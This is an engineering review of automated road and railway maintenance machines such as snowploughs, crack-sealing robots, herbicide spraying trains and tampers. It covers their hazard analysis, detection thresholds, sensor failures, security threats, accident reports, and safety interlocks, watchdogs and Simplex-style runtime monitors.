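A rotary snowplough cuts into the bank of snow at the roadside and throws it off the road through a chute. On expressways in northern Japan, one person drives at about 3 km/h while another aims the chute and watches the surroundings. The expressway operator NEXCO East Japan's announcement *高速道路本線でのロータリ除雪車の自動化実演を初公開* (2021) describes an automated version that does both jobs. The machine finds its position by satellite and compares it with a detailed map. The controller steers along a planned line and turns the chute away from places marked on the map as no-throw areas, such as road signs and emergency telephones.

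The description mentions no learned model. A map has an advantage over a camera here because it still works when a blizzard hides the road and the guardrail is buried. But it won't show a car that has just broken down, so NEXCO East Japan planned to keep one operator aboard to watch for stopped vehicles and trigger an emergency stop.

Two of these machines went into operation in 2023 between Iwamizawa and Bibai, in Hokkaido. The operator touches neither the steering wheel nor the levers, according to NEXCO East Japan (2023), but the company initially kept the crew at two while it examined how many people each situation required.

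Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) presents a scheme in which one operator still drives and the equipment works automatically. Sensors help to check for other vehicles and obstacles, a job that NEXCO East Japan leaves to a person.

Image recognition does come into NEXCO East Japan's salting system. NEXCO East Japan's *Autonomous driving of sign vehicles (following rotary snowplows)*, a set of posters, describes the steps:

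1. An image classifier and a road sensor determine the condition of the surface.
2. A control-desk system combines this with forecasts to decide which sections need salt and how much.
3. A hopper loads that amount onto a vehicle.
4. The vehicle spreads the salt automatically in the chosen sections.

The company does not say whether the classifier is a learned model, as most now are, or whether someone at the control desk has to approve the plan. If nobody does, this is an actuating system with an unusually long delay, during which the road can freeze or thaw. NEXCO East Japan reports using about 7% less salt than before. A mild winter could easily produce a difference of that size, so the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with similar roads in the same season.

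The company is also developing a driverless warning vehicle to follow the plough, and tested it on expressways in the 2024 financial year, according to NEXCO East Japan's *Responding to heavy snowfall and climate change*.

### Road-repair robots

Robotiz3d, a British company working with the University of Liverpool, has built a prototype called ARRES Prevent. It scans the road, uses a learned model to find and assess cracks, and fills them to keep water out. Its first test outside the laboratory was in Hertfordshire (Ames, 2024, *Pothole-preventing robot passes first road test*). The vehicle can scan at 50 to 60 mph but slows to about 5 mph to apply its bitumen-based sealant (The Times, 2025). Published accounts describe the robot filling cracks automatically and do not mention anyone approving each repair, so it appears to be an actuating system.

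The Local Government Association's *Hertfordshire County Council* gives the fullest account of the trial. It states that scanning local roads raised the system's accuracy in identifying potholes from 66% to 100%, but it does not give the number of potholes or indicate whether the team tested the model on roads outside its training data. If the test had included 20 potholes and the model had found them all, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. The figure also measures how well the system identifies potholes, although the robot's job is to seal cracks.

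The pilot sealed only a small number of cracks, and the council's engineers have not yet judged how well the repairs last. Good publicity was one of the project's two stated aims, which is a reason for some caution about the enthusiastic parts of the account. The council and its contractor were still writing a procedure for using the robot near road crews. A larger machine for repairing potholes, ARRES Ultra, is still in development, according to BGR's *Robots Can Now Find And Repair Even The Biggest Potholes*.

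### Force, reversibility and time to intervene

The table compares the machines whose tools move automatically. For the snowplough and the repair robot, the time listed is how long each takes to travel 10 m at working speed, which is a rough guide to how quickly someone aboard or nearby would have to react.

| Machine | Force of the tool | Undoing a mistake | Time to intervene | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
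| Spraying train | Low: a jet of liquid | Nobody can recover the herbicide | 0.3 to 3.6 s from image to nozzle | In service |
| Tamper with AI assistant | High: vibrating steel tines, and equipment that lifts the track | Another pass can correct the track position but not a broken sleeper | Unlimited before confirmation, about 1 s during the squeeze | In service |
| Rotary snowplough | High: cutting gear and thrown snow | Crews can clear misplaced snow but must replace a broken sign | 12 s | In service, no learned model described |
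| ARRES Prevent | Low: a flow of sealant | Crews can probably remove the sealant | 4.5 s | Trial |

A forceful tool can still leave an operator time to act. At 3 km/h, the snowplough takes more than half a minute to reach a stopped car 30 m ahead, so an operator who spots the car has time to stop the machine. Extra time helps only if a person can tell from the cab that something is wrong. The spraying train's tool is much gentler, but nobody aboard could check each nozzle command in the second or two before the valve opens.

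On the tamper, the operator has time to check the machine's plan almost entirely because of the confirmation step. The operator can study a doubtful turnout for a minute before pressing the pedal. Without that step, as in the 2025 demonstration, the person monitoring has to notice an error while the machine is carrying it out, when the tines may be in the ballast and the track lifted. Stopping then may prevent further damage, but it can leave the track unsafe for the next train.

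## How the loop can cause harm

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by working out what happens when each part of a machine breaks. This method finds faults such as a valve that sticks open, but it easily misses hazards that involve no broken part. For example, a train can spray herbicide into a stream even though its camera, computer and valves all work properly.

The Associated Press described an accident of this kind in Abingdon, Virginia, where herbicide from a weed-spraying train reached four children playing by the fence of a day-care centre. Two of them complained of itching and irritated eyes. The railway said that the wind had shifted. The AP did not mention a faulty valve or a learned model, and even perfect weed recognition would not have kept the spray off the children.

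Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that it assumes unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the method to a medical robot, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to systems that contain learned models.

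### Four kinds of unsafe command

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a polluted stream. They then draw the control loops, showing the commands each controller issues and the feedback it receives. Next, they work out how each command could be unsafe, and finally they look for possible causes. If they add a controller to prevent an unsafe command, they repeat the analysis, because the new controller can go wrong too. For example, a filter meant to remove false detections might also remove real ones.

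*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to a herbicide nozzle and the tines of a tamper.

| The command is | Opening a nozzle | Lowering and squeezing the tines |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The weed survives, and the railway pays for another treatment | The gap under the sleeper stays empty, and passing trains strain the track |
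| Given when it should not be | Herbicide reaches a track worker, a neighbour or the life in a stream | The tines hit a cable, a point machine or a person |
| Given too early or too late | Herbicide lands beside the plant, or beyond the edge of a no-spray area | The tines come down on a sleeper instead of next to it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The plant gets too little herbicide and recovers, or the excess drains through the ballast | The stones stay loose, or the tines wear them down |

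The commands to close the valve and raise the tines need the same analysis, but their failures have different consequences. A weed survives if the "open" command is missing, whereas herbicide keeps running onto the track if the "close" command is missing. If the "raise" command is missing when the tamper moves off, the machine drags its tines into the next sleeper.

Thomas adds that accidents often happen when a controller's process model, its internal picture of whatever it controls, is wrong. On a spraying train, this picture includes the train's position and speed, the state of the valves and the plants on the track. The learned model supplies only the information about the plants. A controller can therefore spray the wrong place because the learned model misclassified a shadow as a leaf, or because a worn wheel gave it the wrong position. The process model can also lack information altogether,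 as it lacked information about the wind in Abingdon.

### Unequal costs and the detection threshold

Spraying the wrong thing can do far more harm than missing a weed, which then needs extra treatment. After the Abingdon accident, railway workers washed the centre's outdoor toys and began replacing 105 tons of sand in the play area. French authorities have used HardSPEC, a British computer model, to assess the risk that railway herbicide poses to aquatic life. In 2015 they asked Anses, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health safety, to adapt the model to French spraying trains.

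A dangerous mistake with a tamper can happen within a second. The tines can push through packed stone, so they can kill a person. They can also sever a signalling cable, which can stop traffic on the line.

The operator can influence which errors the system makes by changing the detection threshold. A learned model typically gives each possible detection a score between 0 and 1, and the controller acts only if the score is above the threshold. In an invented example, a train passes 10,000 patches of track, 1,000 of which contain a weed. Missing a weed counts as a loss of one unit, and wasting herbicide on a bare patch counts as a loss of a tenth of a unit.

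| Threshold | Weeds missed | Bare patches sprayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 250 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 120 + 9 = 129 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 10 | 300 + 1 = 301 |

The lowest threshold is the cheapest here because herbicide costs less than a surviving weed. If *p* is the probability that a patch contains a weed, opening the valve has the lower expected cost when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.1, or when *p* is above about 0.09. This rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 9% of the patches scored 0.09 contain a weed. Developers have to check this because the scores of learned models are often too high or too low.

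Suppose that one in a hundred valve openings happens over water or close to a person. At a threshold of 0.3, the train sprays 1,210 patches, and about 12 of the openings could do harm. At 0.8, it sprays 710 patches, and about 7 could do harm. The higher threshold leaves 260 more weeds alive and still allows more than half of the dangerous openings, because most of them are correct detections, such as a real weed on the bank of a stream. To protect the stream, the railway needs an interlock, a separate condition that keeps the valve shut there however high the score is.

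On a tamper, the model looks for obstacles. Missing one is dangerous, while a false detection only leaves a stretch untamped or gives the operator something to check, so the threshold should be low. But if the table described cables instead of weeds, the tines would still come down on 40 of them at a threshold of 0.3, which no railway would accept.

Real detectors show a similar trade-off between missed weeds and false detections. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) reports results for detectors of three sizes trained on pictures of garden weeds. The smallest found 93.3% of the weeds, and 96.8% of its detections were correct. The next size up found 96.6% of the weeds, but only 94.7% of its detections were correct. For every 1,000 weeds, the larger model would find about 34 more and make about 23 more false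 detections. This comparison is between two models, but an operator who lowers the threshold on a single model accepts the same kind of trade-off.

### Failures with no broken part

Light and weather can lead to a wrong command even when the camera and model are working. Low sun can turn part of the image white, and snow can hide the plants completely. Rain darkens the stones and adds bright reflections, so the same weed on the same ballast produces different pixel values from those in the model's training images.

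Cameras at level crossings have comparable problems. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, describes how snow and ice can build up on a lens and temporarily block the camera's view. Fog can also scatter light back into the camera, especially at night, and cover the picture with a pale glare. A spraying train with its own lamps could cause the same glare, though its cameras look through much less air than a camera watching a whole crossing.

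A dirty lens is hard to notice afterwards. Mud on part of the lens hides the same strip of track for kilometres, and the system records that strip as free of weeds. An operator could look for this pattern in the records, since a strip is unlikely to stay clear for 20 km while the strips on either side are full of plants.

A green threshold still works on a new plant species, but a species-recognition model like the one in *System and method for railway weeding* can score a plant only against the species on its list. It may miss an unlisted plant or mistake it for a listed one and trigger the wrong product. Software that flags unfamiliar images during operation can catch some of these errors.

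Finally, a knock or a loose bracket can move the camera. The picture stays sharp and the model still finds the plants, but the controller calculates the wrong position for them. If a camera 2 m above the track points straight down, a tilt of one degree shifts the calculated position by 3.5 cm, which hardly matters. If the camera is 3 m up and points at the track 10 m ahead, the same tilt causes an error of more than 60 cm. Engineers can detect that the camera has moved by checking where the rails appear in the picture, since the distance between them is known.

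### Measured losses in changed conditions

Bad training data can produce the same kind of failure. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, tested models that mark vegetation in pictures taken from the front of a train. They trained each model either on an older railway dataset, which does not label plants growing on the track as vegetation, or on their own dataset, which does. The score is the area covered by both the model's marking and the correct marking, as a percentage of the area covered by either.

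For low-growing plants across the whole picture, one model scored 41.4 with the older collection and 52.5 with the new one. Between the rails, its scores were 0.1 and 39.9. It was therefore almost impossible to tell from the whole-picture score that the first version failed to detect weeds between the rails, where a spraying train most needs to find them. The comparison between the rails uses only 65 pictures, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the better score is low, although weeds are easier to detect with a camera pointed down at the ballast from close range.

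Most other studies report mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds and is given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps the real object's box by at least a set amount, and stricter versions of the score require more overlap.

Guo and Rambach (2025), in *SynRailObs*, measured how weather and darkness affect the detection of obstacles such as people, rocks and branches. They trained four detectors on artificial images and tested them at an 80 m site in Chengdu with equipment that simulates rain and fog. The detectors scored 59 to 64 in normal conditions, 50 to 54 in rain and 29 to 34 in the dark. Guo and Rambach think the training images included too few dark and foggy scenes. Darkness should affect a spraying train less, because the train carries its own lamps.

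The same study reports higher accuracies, above 90%, for whole events, but there the software took a majority vote over 150 frames from a 15-second video. A nozzle on a moving train has to open or stay shut after far fewer pictures of the plant.

The largest drops in detection score come from farm images. Zdraveska and colleagues trained a detector on each of seven collections and tested it on all of them. The average score was 60.3 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection, and 14.8 when they came from different ones. Part of that drop has little to do with railways. The test pictures often contained crops missing from the training pictures, and any crop reported as a weed counted as an error, but a track has no crops. The score also depends on how tightly the boxes fit, which matters little for a nozzle that treats a metre of track. The drop is still a good reason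 not to assume that a detector trained in one country will work in another.

A small amount of local data sometimes solves the problem. For *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026), Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues photographed weeds in cotton fields from a drone and compared the photographs with an existing soybean collection from the same region.

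| Training and test | Trained on the other crop only | After adding 25 labelled local images | Trained on the test crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, then soybean | 57.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Soybean, then cotton | 7.5 | 9.4 | 37.4 |

In soybean, 25 labelled images were enough to recover the whole loss. In cotton, they made hardly any difference, even though the region and the method of photography were the same. Two methods that adapt a model with unlabelled local images both made the soybean result worse. A railway therefore can't know in advance how many local images will be enough. It has to label some, train the model on them and test it on others.

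Conditions change even at a familiar site, which can make detection less accurate. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026) reports that scores for detecting flowers and pods on cowpea plants fell by roughly 10 to 15% from one year to another. A spraying train that passed its tests last summer could lose some accuracy this summer with no change to its software. The balance between missed weeds and false detections can also shift, because a threshold chosen on last year's pictures may produce more of either on this year's.

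### Deliberate interference

An attacker can choose when and where to disrupt a machine, whereas weather affects it at random. The main international standards for protecting industrial control systems are the IEC 62443 series. CLC/TS 50701, a European specification, applies the same approach to railways. IEC 62443 has four security levels, ranging from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources. Unlike safety integrity levels, these do not correspond to failure rates, because nobody can estimate how often someone will attack a particular train.

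The simplest way to interfere with the system is to alter or place objects in the camera's view. Researchers have made image-recognition software misread road signs by putting stickers on them. On a spraying train, a similar trick would probably waste some herbicide or leave a few weeds unsprayed. The trick is more serious when the model has to detect people or cables. Engineers can defend against it by cross-checking the camera with a different kind of sensor. For example, a flat printed pattern might look like an obstacle to a camera, but a laser scanner would show that it has no height.

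False satellite signals can give the vehicle the wrong position. Many spraying vehicles use satellite positioning, including the regional trains and trucks described in *Weed Control on Tracks*, a presentation by the French national railway, SNCF. Some trains rely on their position to shut off the nozzles near water. If a false signal places a train 200 m behind its real location, the nozzles stay active for the first 200 m of the protected stretch, or 12 seconds at 60 km/h.

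The controller can compare the satellite position with the distance measured at the wheels. A sudden jump of 200 m is easy to detect this way. A slow drift is harder to detect, because a wheel sensor with an error of 2% is 20 m out after a kilometre. The controller can correct both measurements using electronic tags at known points beside the track. Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast data that lets a receiver authenticate their messages, although an attacker may still be able to record a genuine signal and replay it. When the sources disagree, the controller should keep the nozzles closed.

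An attacker could also tamper with a software update. The usual defence is a digital signature. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the vehicle installs it only if a matching public key confirms that nobody has changed it since. The signature needs to cover the learned model, the detection threshold and the map of no-spray areas as well as the program. Nobody could find tampering by reading the model, which is a long list of numbers. The middle-sized detector that Zdraveska and colleagues tested has 9.5 million of them. The signature shows only where the file came from, so if someone corrupted the training images before the supplier trained the model, the vehicle would still accept the result as genuine.

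The last route is the vehicle's control network, through which an intruder could send commands directly to the valves or tools. Envu's British trains, for example, send their spraying records to a database, so their computers have some connection to the outside. IEC 62443 recommends dividing such a system into zones and controlling the connections between them. The part that sends records could then read data from the valve controller but not write to it. The valve controller should also authenticate each command, so that it ignores messages from a device an intruder has plugged in. The maintenance laptop needs particular attention because it has a legitimate reason to connect to almost everything.

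Security checks can also create hazards. If a valve controller rejects a genuine "close" command because a security key has expired, the valve stays open. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find failures like this. Designers therefore have to ensure that security checks can block a movement but not a stop. EU machinery law also sets requirements on tampering.

### Accident reports

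On January 31, 2021, a tamper struck and killed a track worker near Vail, Arizona. *Union Pacific Railroad Employee Fatality* (2022), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, describes an ordinary machine with an experienced operator. The worker was walking about 21 m ahead of the machine, marking sleepers with paint. The operator meant to move forward past five sleepers and remembered releasing the joystick, which should have stopped the machine. It continued about 21 m past where it should have stopped.

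Investigators found no defect that could have contributed to the accident. In tests, releasing the joystick stopped the tamper within about 1.5 m, and pressing the emergency stop stopped it within 3.4 m. In the accident, the operator had about nine seconds to press the emergency stop, but he panicked and did not. He finally stopped the machine by dropping its tines into the ballast.

In STPA's terms, the command to move forward probably lasted too long and the command to stop never came. An automatic controller would not panic, but it could make the same two errors if it had no information that a person was ahead.

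Other recent accidents also involved machines under human control:

- In 2021, a machine that drives spikes into sleepers reversed over a worker in Pennsylvania. NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Contract Roadway Worker Fatality* identifies inaudible warning devices as a safety issue.
- In August 2023, a reversing sleeper-drilling machine killed a worker who was using a leaf blower on the same track, according to NTSB's *Middlesex Corporation Employee Fatality on Housatonic Railroad Company-Operated Line*.
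- In November 2023, a vehicle ran into one end of a stationary tamper in Kent at about 20 km/h and pushed it into a driver at the other end. RAIB's *Collision between on-track machines near to Strood* (2024), by the British rail accident investigator, found that a risky way of coupling the vehicles had become normal practice.
- In February 2024, a road-rail vehicle injured a worker walking along the track in Northamptonshire, as *Track worker struck by a road-rail vehicle at Braybrooke, 6 February 2024* (2024) describes.
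- In the same month, a machine that shapes the ballast killed a foreman in North Carolina. Its operator was unaware of him and its change-of-direction alarm was not working, according to Trains' *NTSB issues final report on 2024 CSX maintenance-of-way fatality*.
- In April 2024, the bucket of an excavator on rails killed a track manager in Arkansas, according to another report titled NTSB's *Union Pacific Railroad Employee Fatality*.

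In six of the seven accidents, a vehicle moved into a person, and only the excavator accident involved the tool. A hazard analysis limited to the part of the machine that the learned model controls would therefore miss the most common danger in these reports.

None of the seven accidents was attributed to a learned model, and no known British or American investigation has attributed a maintenance machine accident to one. Such an accident may still have happened, particularly in other countries. Few maintenance machines let a learned model command a tool, so there have been few opportunities for one. Rail investigators also concentrate on collisions and injuries. If a train sprayed a stream by mistake, it might go unnoticed, and if someone did notice, the case would probably go to an environmental regulator.

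Operating records could give a better idea of the risk, but they would need to cover a long distance. Even if someone confirmed that Envu's system injured nobody over the 54,000 km it covered in 2025, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one injury every 18,000 km.

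## Interlocks, independent monitors and the safe state

The main defence against a model's errors is to give the final decision to simpler equipment that engineers have checked separately. The model requests a movement, and this equipment allows or blocks it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. Developers can make the learned controller as capable as they like, but it keeps its authority over the machine only while an independent monitor confirms that certain conditions hold.

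*AgriSense* (2026) describes a robot in a simulated greenhouse. A learned model proposes actions, and conventional controllers check them and carry them out, so the model never has direct access to a safety-critical actuator.

### The permission logic

An engineer can write the permission for a herbicide nozzle as a logical AND:

open the valve = model request AND speed in range AND location allowed AND no person in the zone AND data fresh AND supervisor enabled

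The valve opens only if all six terms are true. The table shows one reasonable way to handle each term when it becomes false.

| Term | What makes it false | What the machine does | What makes it true again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model request | The model finds no plant | Keeps the valve closed, as on most of the track | The next detection |
| Speed in range | The train is too slow or too fast for accurate timing | Closes all nozzles and records the untreated stretch | A few seconds at a permitted speed |
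| Location allowed | The nozzle is in a no-spray area, or its position is unknown | Keeps the nozzles closed, however high the model's score | Leaving the area and its margin |
| No person in the zone | A sensor detects someone, or stops reporting that the zone is clear | Closes the nozzles (a forceful tool would also have to stop) | A check and reset by the supervisor |
| Data fresh | The newest image or position is too old | Closes the nozzles and discards waiting commands | An unbroken run of punctual data |
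| Supervisor enabled | The supervisor switches spraying off | Closes all nozzles | The supervisor switches it on again |

A checker needs sensor readings, because a command alone doesn't show whether it is safe to carry out. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) gives the example of a command to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The checker should allow the command when the light curtain is clear and deny it when someone has interrupted the beam. If it receives only the command, it must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

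The interlock has to treat a missing signal as false. A person detector should therefore send a continuous "zone clear" signal and stop sending it when someone appears. If the cable breaks, the signal disappears and the valve closes. If the detector instead sent a signal only when it detected a person, a broken cable would look the same as an empty zone and the valve would stay open.

Six conditions can seem safer than they are, because they do not all protect against the same accident. If the location condition is wrongly true above a stream, the other five do not protect the water, and only a second location check based on different information would.

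The conditions also need to be physically hard to bypass. One way is to put two switches in series in the valve's power supply. The model's computer operates one and the permission logic operates the other, so even if the computer commands every nozzle to open at once, none can open without permission.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes checks at two stages. A decision gate screens the plan before the robot starts, and an action gate restricts individual commands just before they reach the hardware. On a tamper, a decision gate could reject a plan to work above a cable marked on the map, while an action gate could stop the tines if a person came close.

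### Watchdogs, valves and feedback

A frozen computer can't report that it has frozen, so a separate circuit called a watchdog timer counts down and cuts the power to the valves if it reaches zero. The main program prevents this by resetting the timer regularly. Suppose the program resets it after every image, which on a train at 60 km/h could be every 60 milliseconds. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, the train travels at most 3.3 m after the last reset before the watchdog cuts the power.

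The watchdog shows only that some part of the program is still running. A program could keep resetting the timer while the camera kept delivering the same image. To prevent this, the program should reset the timer only after completing a full cycle with a new image, which it should recognise by its serial number and capture time.

Cutting the power stops the spray only if the valve closes without power. In a suitable solenoid valve, current holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it when the current stops. Herbicide left in the pipe below the valve can still drip from the nozzle. *Advice for functional inspection of special spraying trains and other vehicles* (Balsari, Kole and Kramer, 2016) recommends that inspectors check that a nozzle has stopped dripping continuously five seconds after its jet collapses. A train at 50 km/h travels 69 m in that time. The guidance also requires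 that an operator can switch off all the nozzles at once, and that the trigger of a hand-held lance can be locked closed but not open.

Dirt can still jam a spring-loaded valve, so the controller uses a flow meter in the supply pipe to check that the valve has closed. If the controller has commanded every nozzle to close and liquid is still flowing, either a valve is open or a pipe is leaking, and the controller can close a main valve further upstream. Crews should operate that main valve at the start of each shift, because a valve that is never closed may seize unnoticed. A pump that keeps running against closed valves needs a return pipe to the tank, or the pressure will rise.

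On a tamper, position switches do the same job as the flow meter. A command to raise the tines does not guarantee that they are up, so the machine should not move until a switch on the tamping unit confirms that they are.

Engineers can also limit the commands themselves. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) includes such limits in a framework for machines ranging from delivery robots to road-repair robots, but has no test results yet. For a nozzle, a useful limit is how long one command can keep the valve open. If each "open" command expires after 100 milliseconds unless the controller renews it, a lost "close" command wastes herbicide on only about 1.4 m of track at 50 km/h. Limiting the depth of a tamper's tines is less helpful, because tines at a normal depth can still cut a cable.

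### No-spray maps

A map can protect groundwater zones that a camera cannot detect, because nothing on the ballast shows where they begin. Natural Resources Wales' *using herbicides on railways* lists places where groundwater is highly sensitive, including lines that pass through certain groundwater protection zones or within 500 m of the source of some drinking-water supplies. Agroscope's *Alternatives to the Use of Glyphosate at Train Stations* reports that the French railway's new spraying trains store all groundwater protection zones, with safety margins, in a satellite-based system that automatically interrupts spraying. On the British trains, the automatic shut-off also covers watercourses and bridges. Landscape and Amenity's *Landmark collaboration delivers high tech weed control to railways* (2021) quotes a description of it as a second layer of protection for the operators.

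The margin has to cover the distance the train travels before the spray stops. If the valves and pipes need one second, about the delay given in Bilberry's patent, a train at 60 km/h travels 16.7 m in that time. An assumed position error of 10 m brings the margin to about 27 m. If the nozzles then drip for the full five seconds that the inspection guidance allows, the last drops fall 83 m further on. The quantity is small, but a railway may still want to slow the train or widen the margin near a drinking-water source.

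The location check must also use the position of the nozzles. Suppose the satellite antenna is at the front of the train, 50 m ahead of the nozzles, and the software does not correct for this distance. The nozzles close 50 m before they enter a protected area, which is harmless, but they reopen 50 m before they leave it. If the train runs in the other direction, with the nozzles leading, they close only once they are 50 m inside the area.

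Maps also go out of date, so the controller can block spraying when its map has expired and treat any stretch without map data as a no-spray area.

### Shared causes

Two protective devices are much less useful if the same event can disable both. Suppose each device fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. But if 5% of each device's failures come from a cause that affects both, they fail together at least 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or one time in 20,000. Reliability engineers call this shared proportion the beta factor. In this example, it makes both devices fail together about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

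*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that duplicated components may still share software, communications, calibration or power. Complete failure of a shared power supply is fairly harmless because the valves then close. A brief drop in voltage when a pump starts is more dangerous, since it could freeze both the model's computer and the monitor but leave enough current to hold the valves open.

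In the permission logic above, the speed, location and freshness terms could all depend on one satellite receiver. If the receiver loses its signal in a cutting and keeps repeating its last position and speed with new time stamps, all three terms stay true while the train approaches a stream. The cross-check against the wheel sensor would reveal the problem, and it also helps against false satellite signals. Engineers can look for such weak points by tracing each term back to its sensor, cable, power supply and software, and noting anything that more than one term depends on.

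### The Simplex architecture

If the safe response is to close a valve, an interlock or monitor only has to refuse permission. But a heavy machine that is already moving may need something to take over and steer it, slow it down or lift its tool.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced, is a common way to arrange this. It has three parts:

- a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify fully, such as a neural network
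- a simple controller that engineers have verified, which may do the job slowly or only bring the machine to a safe state
- a decision module, also verified, which determines which of the two controls the machine.

According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have applied the architecture to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Zheng and colleagues distinguish switching to the simple controller from "shielding", in which the safety layer only blocks or changes a particular action. The nozzle interlock is a shield, so it can block one command and allow the next.

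The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before a safety limit is broken, while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A machine moving at 20 km/h towards a worker 2 m away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anyone, but the state isn't recoverable if the machine needs 5 m to stop.

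The decision module also has to allow for the time between its checks. A common method is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks and switch that much earlier. At 20 km/h, a machine moves 0.56 m in a tenth of a second, so a module that checks ten times a second should switch at least 0.56 m before the last recoverable position. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the module likewise switches if the machine could leave the safe region before the next update.

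Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace full advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the architecture still prevented collisions. These checks are useful when the backup is complicated, though a maintenance machine can often use a backup that only brakes or lifts a tool.

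*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) adapts the idea to heavy wheeled robots, drawing on the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety. A neural network normally controls the robot. When a severe disturbance occurs, a lower safety layer switches from the network to a conventional controller. A higher layer monitors the robot whichever controller is active. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) describes a similar design for heavy mobile machines, in which the higher layer can shut the machine down.

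The architecture can also fail from a shared cause. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the capable controller. If everything runs on one computer and the operating system crashes the decision module or the simple controller, the protection is lost. *S3A* describes a version that runs both of these verified parts on a separate chip.

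### The minimum warning distance

For a tool that moves along with the vehicle, engineers can calculate how far ahead the system must detect an obstacle:

minimum warning distance = speed × (detection delay + retraction time)

Suppose a ballast plough (a blade that shapes the stones as the vehicle moves) is heading for a point machine, the detection delay is 0.4 seconds, and the hydraulics need 2 seconds to lift the blade clear.

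| Speed | Distance during detection | Distance during retraction | Minimum warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.6 m | 2.8 m | 3.3 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 m | 5.6 m | 6.7 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.2 m | 11.1 m | 13.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 4.4 m | 22.2 m | 26.7 m |

The detection delay is longer than the processing time alone, because an obstacle may come into view just after one measurement, almost a full cycle before the next. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) allows for this in a monitor that checks predictions of a system's behaviour. If a safe response takes *h* seconds and the monitor takes a measurement every *ε* seconds, the predictions must cover the next *h* + 2*ε* seconds, and each calculation must finish within *ε*. With *h* = 2 and *ε* = 0.2, that gives the 2.4 seconds in the example.

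The same calculation can also set the maximum speed from the detection distance. If the sensor can reliably detect a point machine only 8 m ahead of the blade, the vehicle must not exceed 8 ÷ 2.4 = 3.3 m/s, or 12 km/h. This becomes the upper limit for "speed in range" in the permission logic. Cold, thick hydraulic oil might increase the retraction time to 3 seconds and reduce the limit to about 8.5 km/h. Engineers should therefore use the slowest retraction they expect in service, not the average from a warm workshop.

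The distance needed to brake the whole vehicle grows with the square of its speed. With the same detection delay and an assumed deceleration of 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 5 m to stop from 10 km/h, which is less than it travels before the blade is up. From 40 km/h it needs 66 m to stop, compared with 27 m to lift the blade. In this example, at speeds above about 14 km/h, lifting the blade takes less distance than stopping the vehicle.

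### Monitors that stop the machine too often

A common objection to independent monitors is that they stop the machine too often to be practical. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm in 100,000 checks will stop the machine about every 2.8 hours. False stops become more frequent when several conditions must all be met for the machine to run. If five conditions are each wrongly reported as unmet 1% of the time, independently of each other, the machine loses nearly 5% of its working time. Crews who must repeatedly restart a machine also have a reason to bypass the device that stops it.

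This caution comes partly from how the monitor calculates which states the machine can recover from. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the classic Simplex design marks out these states with an ellipse. An ellipse is easy to calculate with, but it can leave out some recoverable states, so the monitor may intervene unnecessarily. Later methods calculate where the machine could go next, which reduces these interventions but takes more computing.

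Some monitors rarely intervene. In *LabGuard* (2026), monitors for laboratory robots intervened at a rate of 0.5% or less on every task. But the tests ran in a simulator, and the safety layer itself logged most of the violations, so it would not have counted any it missed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports no alarms in fault-free runs. Without a monitor, 83 of the 180 faulty runs left the safe region.

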